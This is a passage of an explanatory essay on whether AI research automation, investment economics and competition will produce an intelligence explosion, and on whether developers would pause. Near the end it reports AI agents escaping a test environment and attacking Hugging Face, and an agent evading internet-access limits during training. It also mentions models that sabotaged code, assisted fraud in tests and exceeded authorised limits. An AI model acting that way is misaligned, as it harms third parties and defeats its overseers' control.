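This could happen because some work is much easier to check than other work. A computer can immediately check whether a program runs faster, and developers can train a model by rewarding it for each success. Nobody can score a long-term business plan that way. Ord isn't sure that systems trained by current methods would excel in fields with no clean, automatic way to grade an answer, even if they had unlimited computing power.

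In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common view that automating AI research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field. He argues that getting good at solving a kind of problem requires a source of such problems. For most human work, the only source is slow and expensive contact with the world, so broad superintelligence would have to wait until people had put AI to work in many places.

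The objection weakens if AI discovers a better way to learn while doing AI research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that needs far less data and keeps learning while it works. A system that had only been trying to raise its test scores might find such an algorithm, and it would then need much less of the experience that Reed considers essential. Cunningham and colleagues still think that a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

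### How much AI research AI now does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular measures of how much AI was contributing to building its successors. One of them, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

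Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, worked at AL4 on 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and release a solution without human help. The figures come from an index that Anthropic compiled from internal records, including Slack messages.

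The change within six months is striking, even allowing for a company measuring itself. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26 percent had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with much of the rest and takes on tasks nobody had time for before, or smaller if people spend long hours checking the results.

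In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of code had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. This helps explain why measures of activity have risen so much faster than other measures. Anthropic's engineers added roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Technical workers in a wider METR survey estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

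AI may also struggle with the parts of research that call for judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call "shadow evaluations". They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same way.

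Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on work that differs from their own approach. The test is still closer to real research than most benchmarks, because nobody had reduced the question to a score in advance.

Anthropic's own comparison of Claude's choices with those people had made during AI research is more favourable to AI. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. Both results may be right, because choosing the next step in a project that people have set up is easier than answering an open question from the beginning. In the growth model's terms, AI already adds a great deal to engineering effort, but the whole loop will stay weaker than that suggests as long as people have to supply the ideas.

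### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

In the same month, 22 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which considers what would happen if AI did take over the whole process. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that automation could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, and automated researchers could add the equivalent of millions.

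The Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, by Dong Jing, describes the calculation behind this claim. The paper it covers cites studies of three areas of AI research that put the return to research effort between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI research became fully automated and returns stayed at that level, progress could become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

The paper also calls this return r, but it is different from the exponent in the growth equation. It is closest to the return to research that Cunningham and colleagues put at 1. If the two are the same quantity, using 1.2 instead of 1 would lower their threshold from 15 percent a point to about 13, and using 1.9 would lower it to about 8. Only the highest value would put the threshold below their estimate of 9 percent.

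The two papers differ mostly because they describe different situations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback was while people still did much of the work, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The September paper describes what could follow once people were no longer needed. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper includes the caveat that limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

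The calculation also assumes that past returns would continue under very different conditions. The historical data come from human researchers, who differ from one another in training and ideas. Millions of copies of one model might duplicate one another's work far more often, which would mean a lower λ in Jones's equation. If the research workforce grew a thousandfold, progress would at first be about 126 times as fast with a λ of 0.7, but about 8 times as fast with a λ of 0.3. Nobody has yet run an automated workforce large enough to show which figure is closer.

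## Whether anyone would pay to build it

Even if automated researchers could make years of AI progress in months, somebody would have to pay for the chips they ran on. Every forecast of a singularity therefore depends on the assumption, often unstated, that at each step some person, company or government will expect a return that justifies the cost.

A government may want weapons and a philanthropist may want a cure, but a company usually wants money. The simplest test for a company is whether pV > C, where p is the chance of success, V is what the company would earn from success, and C is the cost of the next step. A $10 billion project with a one in five chance of earning $100 billion passes, because its expected earnings are $20 billion. If each generation of AI costs more than the last, V or p eventually has to rise too.

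V depends on what buyers want. Someone who pays for a program to do the accounts wants a capable system. They don't necessarily want it to be conscious or to have wishes of its own, and might even pay to avoid that.

V also counts only what the investor can collect, which may be much more or much less than the benefit to everyone else. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a talk in which Geoffrey Hinton said that if he had stock options and wanted a trillion dollars quickly, he would build one huge computer and get on with it. If he cared about the future of humanity, he said, he might make many different bets in the hope of developing better beings. Evidence that AI is profitable therefore explains why companies build it, but doesn't tell us whether they should.

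### The case that nobody would

Naam thought the economic assumption was wrong. His essay first appeared on the blog of Charlie Stross, a fellow science-fiction writer. In its summary he wrote that "lack of incentives means very little strong AI work is happening". His evidence was the commercial AI of the time. Google Search, probably the most profitable AI in the world, ranked documents, caught spam and matched advertisements. None of this was leading toward sentience, and sentience would not have helped Google sell anything. A company building a sentient machine would have to fund research for perhaps decades, with no cap on the cost and no obvious product to sell.

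Naam also thought customers would prefer machines without sentience. A self-driving car with opinions might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods, or ask for a raise. Many people would like an AI secretary that could follow complex instructions and deal with others on their behalf, but its personality could be "all artifice". A truly sentient machine would raise awkward questions, such as whether switching it off was murder and whether it should vote. Naam doubted that any investor or university would want to face these questions, and expected the questions to slow research tremendously.

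Stross had made a similar argument in June 2011. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011), he predicted no takeoff of any kind, only "increasingly solicitous machines" that sense people's needs and respond to them. In a further excerpt, in CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity*, he argued that such machines would be safe because they would treat their users' needs as their own and have no sense of self to compete with those needs. One might harm someone by accident, but he saw virtually no chance that it would raise its own intelligence and acquire new motives. Another novelist, Bruce Sterling, wrote in a commentary for Edge that "a Singularity has no business model".

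In terms of the test above, Naam was saying that V is close to zero and C has no limit. This is persuasive for sentience, but the essay describes machines that are sentient, self-aware, self-motivated and able to reason at least as well as people, and it treats these properties together. If a company can sell the reasoning without the rest, it doesn't need a market for sentience.

### Two replies

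The novelist William Hertling answered that there was plenty of incentive. He pointed to the billions of dollars going into large projects, such as the American BRAIN initiative and the European Human Brain Project, and into many smaller companies. He also thought people wanted machines with personalities. When he asked a conference audience who would like to be friends with Data, the android in *Star Trek*, more than half raised their hands. Lonely old people might want companions, and some patients might choose an artificial psychologist because it was cheap and discreet. He added that similar ethical worries had not stopped people from building nuclear bombs or biological weapons.

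The two brain projects are poor examples because they mainly funded neuroscience rather than general-purpose AI. Hertling's better argument was about initiative. An automated customer-service agent has to please the customer while keeping costs down, so it needs goals and some freedom in how it pursues them. Hertling called this "something like opinions and sentience", but he gave no reason to think the job requires sentience.

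Naam returned to the subject in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, an exchange with the futurist George Dvorsky. Dvorsky said that narrow but powerful systems could bring about a transformation or a disaster without sentience or humanlike reasoning. He expected AI to become a global industry worth many billions of dollars, in which competition would produce increasingly powerful algorithms. Naam repeated that most work in AI had nothing to do with building minds capable of general reasoning. But he agreed that armies would have a reason to let drones act on their own, since radio links are easy to jam and human reflexes are slow.

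Dvorsky's version of the economic assumption is easier to satisfy than the one Naam attacked. It holds if there are customers for each improvement in capability, even if nobody wants a new kind of being.

### What companies have paid for

Large technology companies have since spent more on AI equipment than either man suggested. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which is the money they put into lasting assets such as buildings and chips.

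| Year | Capital spending by the five companies | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and some of the money goes abroad, so the shares of GDP are approximate. No company had given formal guidance for 2027, and Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from contracts, leases and similar disclosures. The forecast for 2026 has held up well. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reported at the end of October that the four largest spenders, a group that excludes Oracle, had spent over $515 billion so far that year and planned to spend $720 to $740 billion for the full year.

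AI companies have also found customers. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, in Financial Express, reports that its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. American rules require the annual figures in such a filing to be audited, but half-year figures usually are not. OpenAI's figures are less certain. Its chief financial officer put annualised revenue above $20 billion for 2025, and in September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year. Both figures are estimates of a full year's revenue based on a shorter recent period, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's accounts.

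Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, about 4 percent of revenue. In 2025 its operating loss was $8.1 billion, well above that year's revenue. The company reported a much larger net loss for the half-year, $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. The charge arose because the company had become more valuable, which raised the value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

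Companies do not publish what they spend on automating AI research, so the best evidence is indirect. One sign is that the share of research computing OpenAI uses for internal AI coding has risen a hundredfold. Another is Anthropic's prospectus, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. This is one commentator's interpretation of a long legal document, but if it is right, it suggests that Anthropic expects a return from strong AI.

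### Capability without sentience

If "strong AI" means systems that can reason about almost anything, Naam was wrong that it would attract little work. His claim was a fair description of his own time, but he also expected the lack of incentive to last.

He mistakenly imagined one enormous research project that would earn nothing until it succeeded. In practice, companies could sell chatbots and coding assistants along the way, and each product helped persuade investors to fund the next. The total cost of reaching human-level AI may still be unlimited, as he said, but nobody had to commit to it in advance.

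The figures don't test his claim about sentience, because no company prices sentience separately. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Hinton's talk that researchers were not creating beings, only "interactive fiction" trained to predict what real beings say. Anthropic's revenue would be the same whether Marcus is right and customers are buying the artifice Naam thought they would prefer, or Hinton is right and they are paying for beings they did not ask for.

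Stross's prediction about will is harder to judge. Customers want machines that serve them, but they also pay for agents that work toward a goal for hours without supervision, so serving a user is compatible with having goals, contrary to what his essay suggests. Systems may also behave in ways their buyers did not want. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) mentions research by Anthropic in which advanced systems sabotaged code and assisted fraud in controlled tests. Developers have a reason to avoid building unruly machines that nobody wants to buy, but they may not know how to avoid it.

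Naam's expectation that ethical trouble would frighten investors looks doubtful so far. According to the same report, some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion even though its prospectus warned of the risks of AI. But those warnings were about harm to people, and nobody yet knows what investors would do if a court ruled that a company's product had rights.

### Whether profit can pay for every step

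Profit can now sustain investment all the way to superintelligence only if each round of AI earns enough, or promises enough, to pay for a more expensive one. An editor at *IEEE Spectrum* described something similar in 2008 when introducing an article by Hanson, in which "capitalist imperatives and technological capabilities drive each other" toward a very strange society.

Wachter and Wachter used the spending to work out how much companies must expect to earn. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar only just pays for itself. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning is proportional to AI's productivity, so if AI becomes 2.7 times as productive, companies want 2.7 times as much equipment. Investment rises much more while they catch up. For example, a hypothetical company that owns $100 worth of equipment and spends $25 a year replacing what wears out would have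 to spend $195, almost eight times as much as usual, to own $270 worth by next year. Using this kind of reasoning, they find that the investment projected for 2027 makes sense if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive.

That boost alone would add about 5 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030. Their more dramatic scenarios, which reach as high as 58 points, require further boosts of the same size, each of which they give a 50 percent chance in each of two years, mainly to represent extreme uncertainty. The spending therefore supports only the low end of the range, since the higher figures depend on these assumed probabilities.

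Even the low end shows what companies appear to believe rather than what will happen. Telecommunications companies spent up to about 1.5 percent of GDP a year in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt when customers did not arrive fast enough. Wachter and Wachter warn that today's companies also risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in line with the spending.

By late 2026, the largest companies could pay for little more from their own income. The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* compares the cash that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta earned from operations with what they spent on property and equipment. In the first nine months of 2025, cash exceeded spending by $144 billion. In the same months of 2026, the companies earned $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion, a difference of only $1.3 billion. (Fitzgerald's total is higher, and counts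 of capital spending often differ in how they treat leased equipment.) Spending had risen by 93 percent and operating cash by 24 percent. If both grew at those rates for one more year, spending would exceed cash by about $340 billion in the first nine months of 2027.

The companies can borrow or sell shares to cover such a gap, and they have begun to. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*, says that Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion. That requires outside investors to share their optimism. In late October, The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) described investors' doubts. Alphabet's advertising sales had grown at their slowest pace in five quarters, and its shares lost nearly $500 billion in value in a day. Google had also added more AI to its search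 engine, and the feature's popularity had made search less profitable.

Google's position also shows why a company might invest in AI even if AI lowers its profits. If customers are leaving for chatbots anyway, the alternative to investing is losing them altogether. V then includes the losses avoided, and competition can keep spending high for a while even if the industry earns no more than before.

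The same earnings reports showed strong demand. Microsoft's cloud business grew by 48 percent in a year and Google's more than doubled. But AI developers are among the biggest customers for these services, and they pay partly with investors' money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about 25 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026, so the company must keep growing very quickly to honour them. He also reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow in that half-year and had spent little of the money it had raised, which makes it a healthier borrower than the comparison with revenue suggests.

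### Power, chips and customers

Supply delays can limit spending even when a company wants to spend more. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft made a small cut to its planned spending for 2026, $5 billion or about 3 percent, because outside suppliers were late in providing capacity.

Electricity is another constraint. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate for 2027 partly on commitments of 2 gigawatts of Amazon's AI chips for OpenAI and 5 gigawatts for Anthropic. If these chips ran continuously, they would use about 61 terawatt-hours a year, around 1.4 percent of American electricity generation. The grid can supply that with effort, but supplying ten or twenty times as much would take a long period of building. A forecast that relies on spending therefore has to allow time for power stations as well as for bottlenecks in research.

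In the end the money has to come from customers, who will keep paying more only if AI makes them more productive. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that workers were using generative AI in only 5.7 percent of working hours by mid-2025. If it made those hours 30 percent more productive, economy-wide output per hour would rise by less than 2 percent. The 5.7 percent figure is more than a year old, and Anthropic's sales alone suggest that use has grown a great deal since.

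If the five companies' spending doubled every year from its 2026 level, it would exceed the GDP of the United States in 2032. The doubling has to stop before then unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an economic singularity, which he defined as growth of 20 percent a year. Computing had become cheaper by about 53 percent a year since 1940, but he pointed out that people can't eat electronic output and that production also needs labour, energy and materials.

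The outcome of his model depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace other inputs. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, companies respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more that its share of their spending rises. If it is below 1, that share falls, and the economy eventually grows only as fast as its scarcest input.

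The growth of output can be written as

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

where g means a growth rate, A is the productivity of capital, K is the amount of capital, L is labour, and α is capital's share of income. Suppose labour is constant and A and K together grow by 15 percent a year. Output grows by 6 percent if α is 0.4 and by 12 percent if it is 0.8. If capital replaces labour easily, α rises toward 1. The extra output also pays for more capital, so K grows faster as well. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10 percent more productive each year. Growth stayed moderate for decades and went off the chart after about 70 years.

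If such a process were under way, several statistics should already be changing. Nordhaus proposed six tests, and in July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated three of them.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result in 2017 | Reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | ambiguous | left out |
| Productivity growth rises | negative | neutral |
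| Capital's share of income rises | positive, but about a century away | strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | negative | left out |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | positive, but more than a century away | mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | negative | left out |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near". Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Capital's share of income was rising by almost half a percentage point a year, a rate that would bring it to 80 percent in about 2100. In his simulation, growth passed 20 percent when capital's share reached that level. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted four of the six predictions as rejected by the data, though Nordhaus called one of those results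 ambiguous in his 2017 version.

The tests improved on arguments from processor speed because they could have given the opposite result. But the data ended around 2015, before the present generation of AI existed. Nordhaus also extended past trends in straight lines, which he admitted was primitive. His own model predicts that change will speed up, so if the model is right, a straight line may put the date too late.

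Failing the test of substitution would not rule out runaway growth either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy that accumulates both capital and the data that make automation possible. Output can become infinite at a finite date when both accumulate, but not when only one does. This can happen even though extra data bring diminishing returns, and the model does not share Nordhaus's assumption that capital easily replaces labour. Like the mathematical singularities in models of AI research, this is a result about equations and does not show that any real economy is on such a path.

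### What the 2026 update found

The Stanford researchers dropped three of the tests. Substitution is hard to measure promptly, and productivity that official statistics miss is hard to measure at all. They also questioned whether a singularity would raise the ratio of capital to output, since each machine might produce more and more as automation spread, which would lower the ratio.

They added other indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. Two gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. Overall, they saw "no decisive evidence".

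Evidence rated "strong" here is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers compare each indicator with what would be normal if its earlier trend had gone flat after 2010. Capital's share of income therefore counts as strong evidence merely because it has kept rising as before. The indicators that would show acceleration most directly, output growth and productivity growth, were all neutral.

National statistics are also late indicators. AI research could speed up sharply inside a few companies well before the statistics changed, so neutral readings are weak evidence of whether that is happening. They are better evidence of whether the wider economy can yet support the spending.

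Some economists expect that support to arrive soon. New technology often follows a J-curve, in which companies spend money on reorganising and training before they see the benefit. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported in February that one expert believed this "harvest phase" was beginning, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Five months later, the tracker still showed no break in labour productivity. Both claims can be true, because growth can double from a low base and stay within its usual range.

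## Whether people or machines would choose to stop

Even if every step toward superintelligence were worth the effort, those able to take the next step might refuse, or someone might stop them. Chalmers considered these "motivational defeaters" the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

### Where the will could fail

Chalmers distinguishes disinclination, such as an engineer declining to train a larger model, from active prevention, such as a government seizing the engineer's chips. He mentions legal, financial and military means of prevention.

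He ranked these defeaters first largely by elimination. He could not exclude a disastrous war or accident, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines. He also thought the case for self-amplifying abilities was good at first sight. He gave no separate argument that people would lose the will to go on, and he called it "far from obvious" that there would be any defeaters.

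Before human-level AI exists, only people can choose to stop developing it. Chalmers thought most people might become reluctant as the singularity drew closer. But only a few thousand people work on the most advanced systems, and they could continue against everyone else's wishes unless somebody prevented them.

Once human-level AI exists, people could decide to use it without building anything more intelligent. They would have better evidence of the dangers by then, but a project to go further would need fewer willing people, because the machines could do much of the research. After that, the decision might pass to machines more intelligent than any human. Chalmers suggests that designers might make these machines unwilling to create successors, or that the machines might be intelligent enough to see that successors were not in their interests. They might also be able to stop everyone else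 from building more intelligent machines.

A defeater matters only if it lasts long enough, and Chalmers doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. A twenty-year ban that began in 2010 would have falsified Vinge's forecast of a singularity by 2030 but made little difference to Chalmers's argument, which allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive.

### The argument from competition

The usual reply is that competition will overcome any reluctance. Vinge argued in his 1993 essay that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it. Each advance in automation, he wrote, brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought the same pressure would defeat attempts to build rules into a superhuman mind. Rules strict enough to work would make the machine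 less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would favour the more dangerous version.

Chalmers heard a military version of the argument at West Point, the US Army's academy. He and a group of cadets and staff discussed whether the armed forces or another part of the government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the risks. The consensus was that they would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. This was one conversation among people whose work involves thinking about rivals, but governments take advice from such people.

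The argument assumes that the advantage is large, that some rival is close enough to take whatever a cautious country or company gives up, and that the rivals cannot verify an agreement to stop together. It also assumes that winning the race will benefit the winner.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenges that last assumption by comparing an arms race with what she calls a "suicide race". Suppose two players each own ten units of wealth and must decide whether to spend one unit building a powerful AI. If only one builds it and nothing goes wrong, the builder takes the other's ten. If something goes wrong, everyone loses ten.

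Grace considers a case where any building brings an even chance of disaster. A player who builds alone can expect to lose one unit, because building uses up one unit and the equal chances of gaining ten and losing ten cancel out. If both build, each can expect to lose six. A player who holds back while the other builds loses ten whether or not disaster occurs. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does. The best choice changes with the chance of disaster, even if the payoffs stay the same.

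| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best reply to a rival who builds | Best reply to a rival who holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | build | build |
| 45% to 90% | build | hold back |
| Above 90% | hold back | hold back |

The payoffs are invented, and Grace points out that human extinction would be a loss far greater than ten times the value of the research. If a disaster lost 100 units instead of ten, the lower boundary in the table would fall from 45 percent to about 8, while the upper one would stay at 90. Many informed estimates are near 8 percent. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* reported that Hinton considered 10 percent "a not unreasonable estimate".

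In the middle range, neither player wants to be the only one building, but each will build if it expects the other to. The size of the prize then matters less than whether the players can trust each other. They also have to agree about the danger. If one player puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent and builds, a rival who puts it at 60 percent still does better by building too. Restraint can therefore depend on the most optimistic player who is able to build.

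Grace also built a model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI that lacks human values has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the other side is racing, and half of any safety work also helps the rival. The player does best by putting all effort into safety and giving up any chance of winning, because a safe victory by the rival is worth more to the player than winning unsafely. Grace considers the model crude, but it shows that even a player facing a determined rival may have no reason to race.

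### Valuable technologies that people left alone

If the competition argument were generally right, valuable technologies would rarely go unused. AI Impacts has collected apparent exceptions and investigated three. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises these three, with estimates of what people gave up.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberate cooling of the climate | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
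| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, accidents and political decisions |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards and medical norms |

The figures for geoengineering and vaccine trials are large even compared with the investment in AI, though the figure for nuclear power is far smaller. But Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that it is often unclear who could have collected the money, which is a serious weakness in the evidence. A vaccine maker would not have earned the trillions that an earlier end to the pandemic was worth to everyone else, and much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air. The temptation facing any one company or country may have been closer to $10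 billion than to $1 trillion. Korzekwa expects AI developers to collect more of the value they create, and their sales since then support him. The three cases show that societies will give up enormous benefits, but they are weaker evidence that a company will give up enormous profits.

Human genetic engineering is a better test, because a country that used it would gain any competitive advantage for itself. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement not to. She also cites penicillin, which nobody tried hard to turn into a drug until 1939, eleven years after Alexander Fleming noticed its effect on bacteria. Nobody was campaigning against it, and infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people usually assume.

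Restraint can also spread without a treaty. Grace gives the example of eating sand, which almost nobody does because almost nobody would gain by it. Similarly, if developers became convinced that a certain kind of AI would probably kill them, they would need no agreement to avoid it, but most of them think the chance is much lower.

### Close rivals and secret programmes

Nuclear weapons come closest to meeting the competition argument's conditions, since a state that builds them gains the advantage itself and often has a hostile neighbour. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. It finds that states gave up most of them, so people who expected every capable state to build the bomb were wrong.

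Most countries have chosen not to build nuclear weapons, but nine have them. That much restraint is a great success in limiting the number of bombs, but it may not be enough to prevent a singularity, which might take only one developer. If ten developers each had a 90 percent chance of holding back, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would hold back is only about 35 percent. Korzekwa similarly argues that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

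Some governments have also cheated. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. Korzekwa calls Soviet research of this kind the best example he can think of where a government did something widely condemned because it thought it could hide it. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the genes of babies. He went to prison, so the prohibition was enforced, but only after the babies had been born.

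AI would also be hard to police because training a model is harder to recognise than building a nuclear plant. Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would easily find the largest computing sites from their electricity use, but would then need a way to check what the chips were doing. If developers could eventually train dangerous systems on much less equipment, even finding the sites would become difficult.

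Public opinion and prestige can break a prohibition as well as create one. Geoengineering was nearly taboo among climate scientists until 2006, when the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. Two years later, the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold. But only the taboo on writing about it had broken. Opponents continued to block even small experiments, and nobody has yet used the technology on a large scale.

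Maas believes people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones that were only planned, such as the physicist Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. When people hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked. Maas's working list had about 160 possible cases of restraint, though he said many needed much more investigation.

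This warning about memory is fair, but a list of abandoned projects can make restraint look more common than it is. Governments dropped nuclear-powered aircraft partly because of the cost, and a 10-gigaton bomb has little military use. Such cases don't show how people treat a technology that works and makes money. Other projects were only delayed. Maas includes a ten-year American military programme to build "machines that think", which the government ended in the early 1990s, and neural networks, which may have lost decades because early funding and computer hardware favoured another approach. Researchers later returned to both aims, and the results now make up most of the AI industry.

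Maas accepts that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Projects were easier to abandon when they needed long development before yielding a profitable product, when one institution controlled them, or when the public found them repellent. AI companies have products to sell at every stage, and several companies and countries are developing AI at once. So although the historical record shows that people don't always build whatever is useful, it gives much less reason to expect them to stop building AI.

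### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The premise about close rivals is now part of a company's own policy. This is good evidence that a promise to stop unilaterally is hard to keep as the technology gets closer, although it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it were well ahead.

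That summer, about 1,337 people from the leading Western AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Clark in *Import AI 467*, they included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and chief scientists and cofounders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The statement warns that automated research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field.

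The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slower pace possible, but they did not ask for a pause. Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, calls the problem one of collective action. The statement shows that many of the people doing the work want to be able to stop, and that they agree the competition argument describes their own position. Some could have slowed the work a little by resigning, but evidently they either thought this would achieve less than a coordinated slowdown or preferred to stay for other reasons.

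In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks afterwards, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) intended for its next products. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), and began to release its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

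A two-week pause sets a company back only slightly. If its models doubled in capability every four months, the pause would leave them about 8 percent less capable than without it. A rival more than two weeks behind could not overtake the company in that time. According to the competition argument, a company will refuse to pause for longer than its lead, and this episode did not test that. OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to act, since few customers want agents that attack other companies.

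The pause OpenAI announced in late September is stronger evidence of a will to stop. The Press Trust of India reported, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), that an agent had evaded limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with software tools for its most capable models. It set no date for resuming training and said it would do so only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

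The scope of this pause matters as well as its length. A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it for research, so delaying release need not slow recursive self-improvement. Stopping the use of the best models with tools would slow it, because AI agents need tools to write and test code. Days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

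OpenAI's actions show that a leading company will give up time and a product when it has specific evidence that its own system is misbehaving. They don't show that it would stop if its systems behaved well while becoming far more intelligent, which is when an intelligence explosion would be most tempting. Its decision also didn't bind anyone else.

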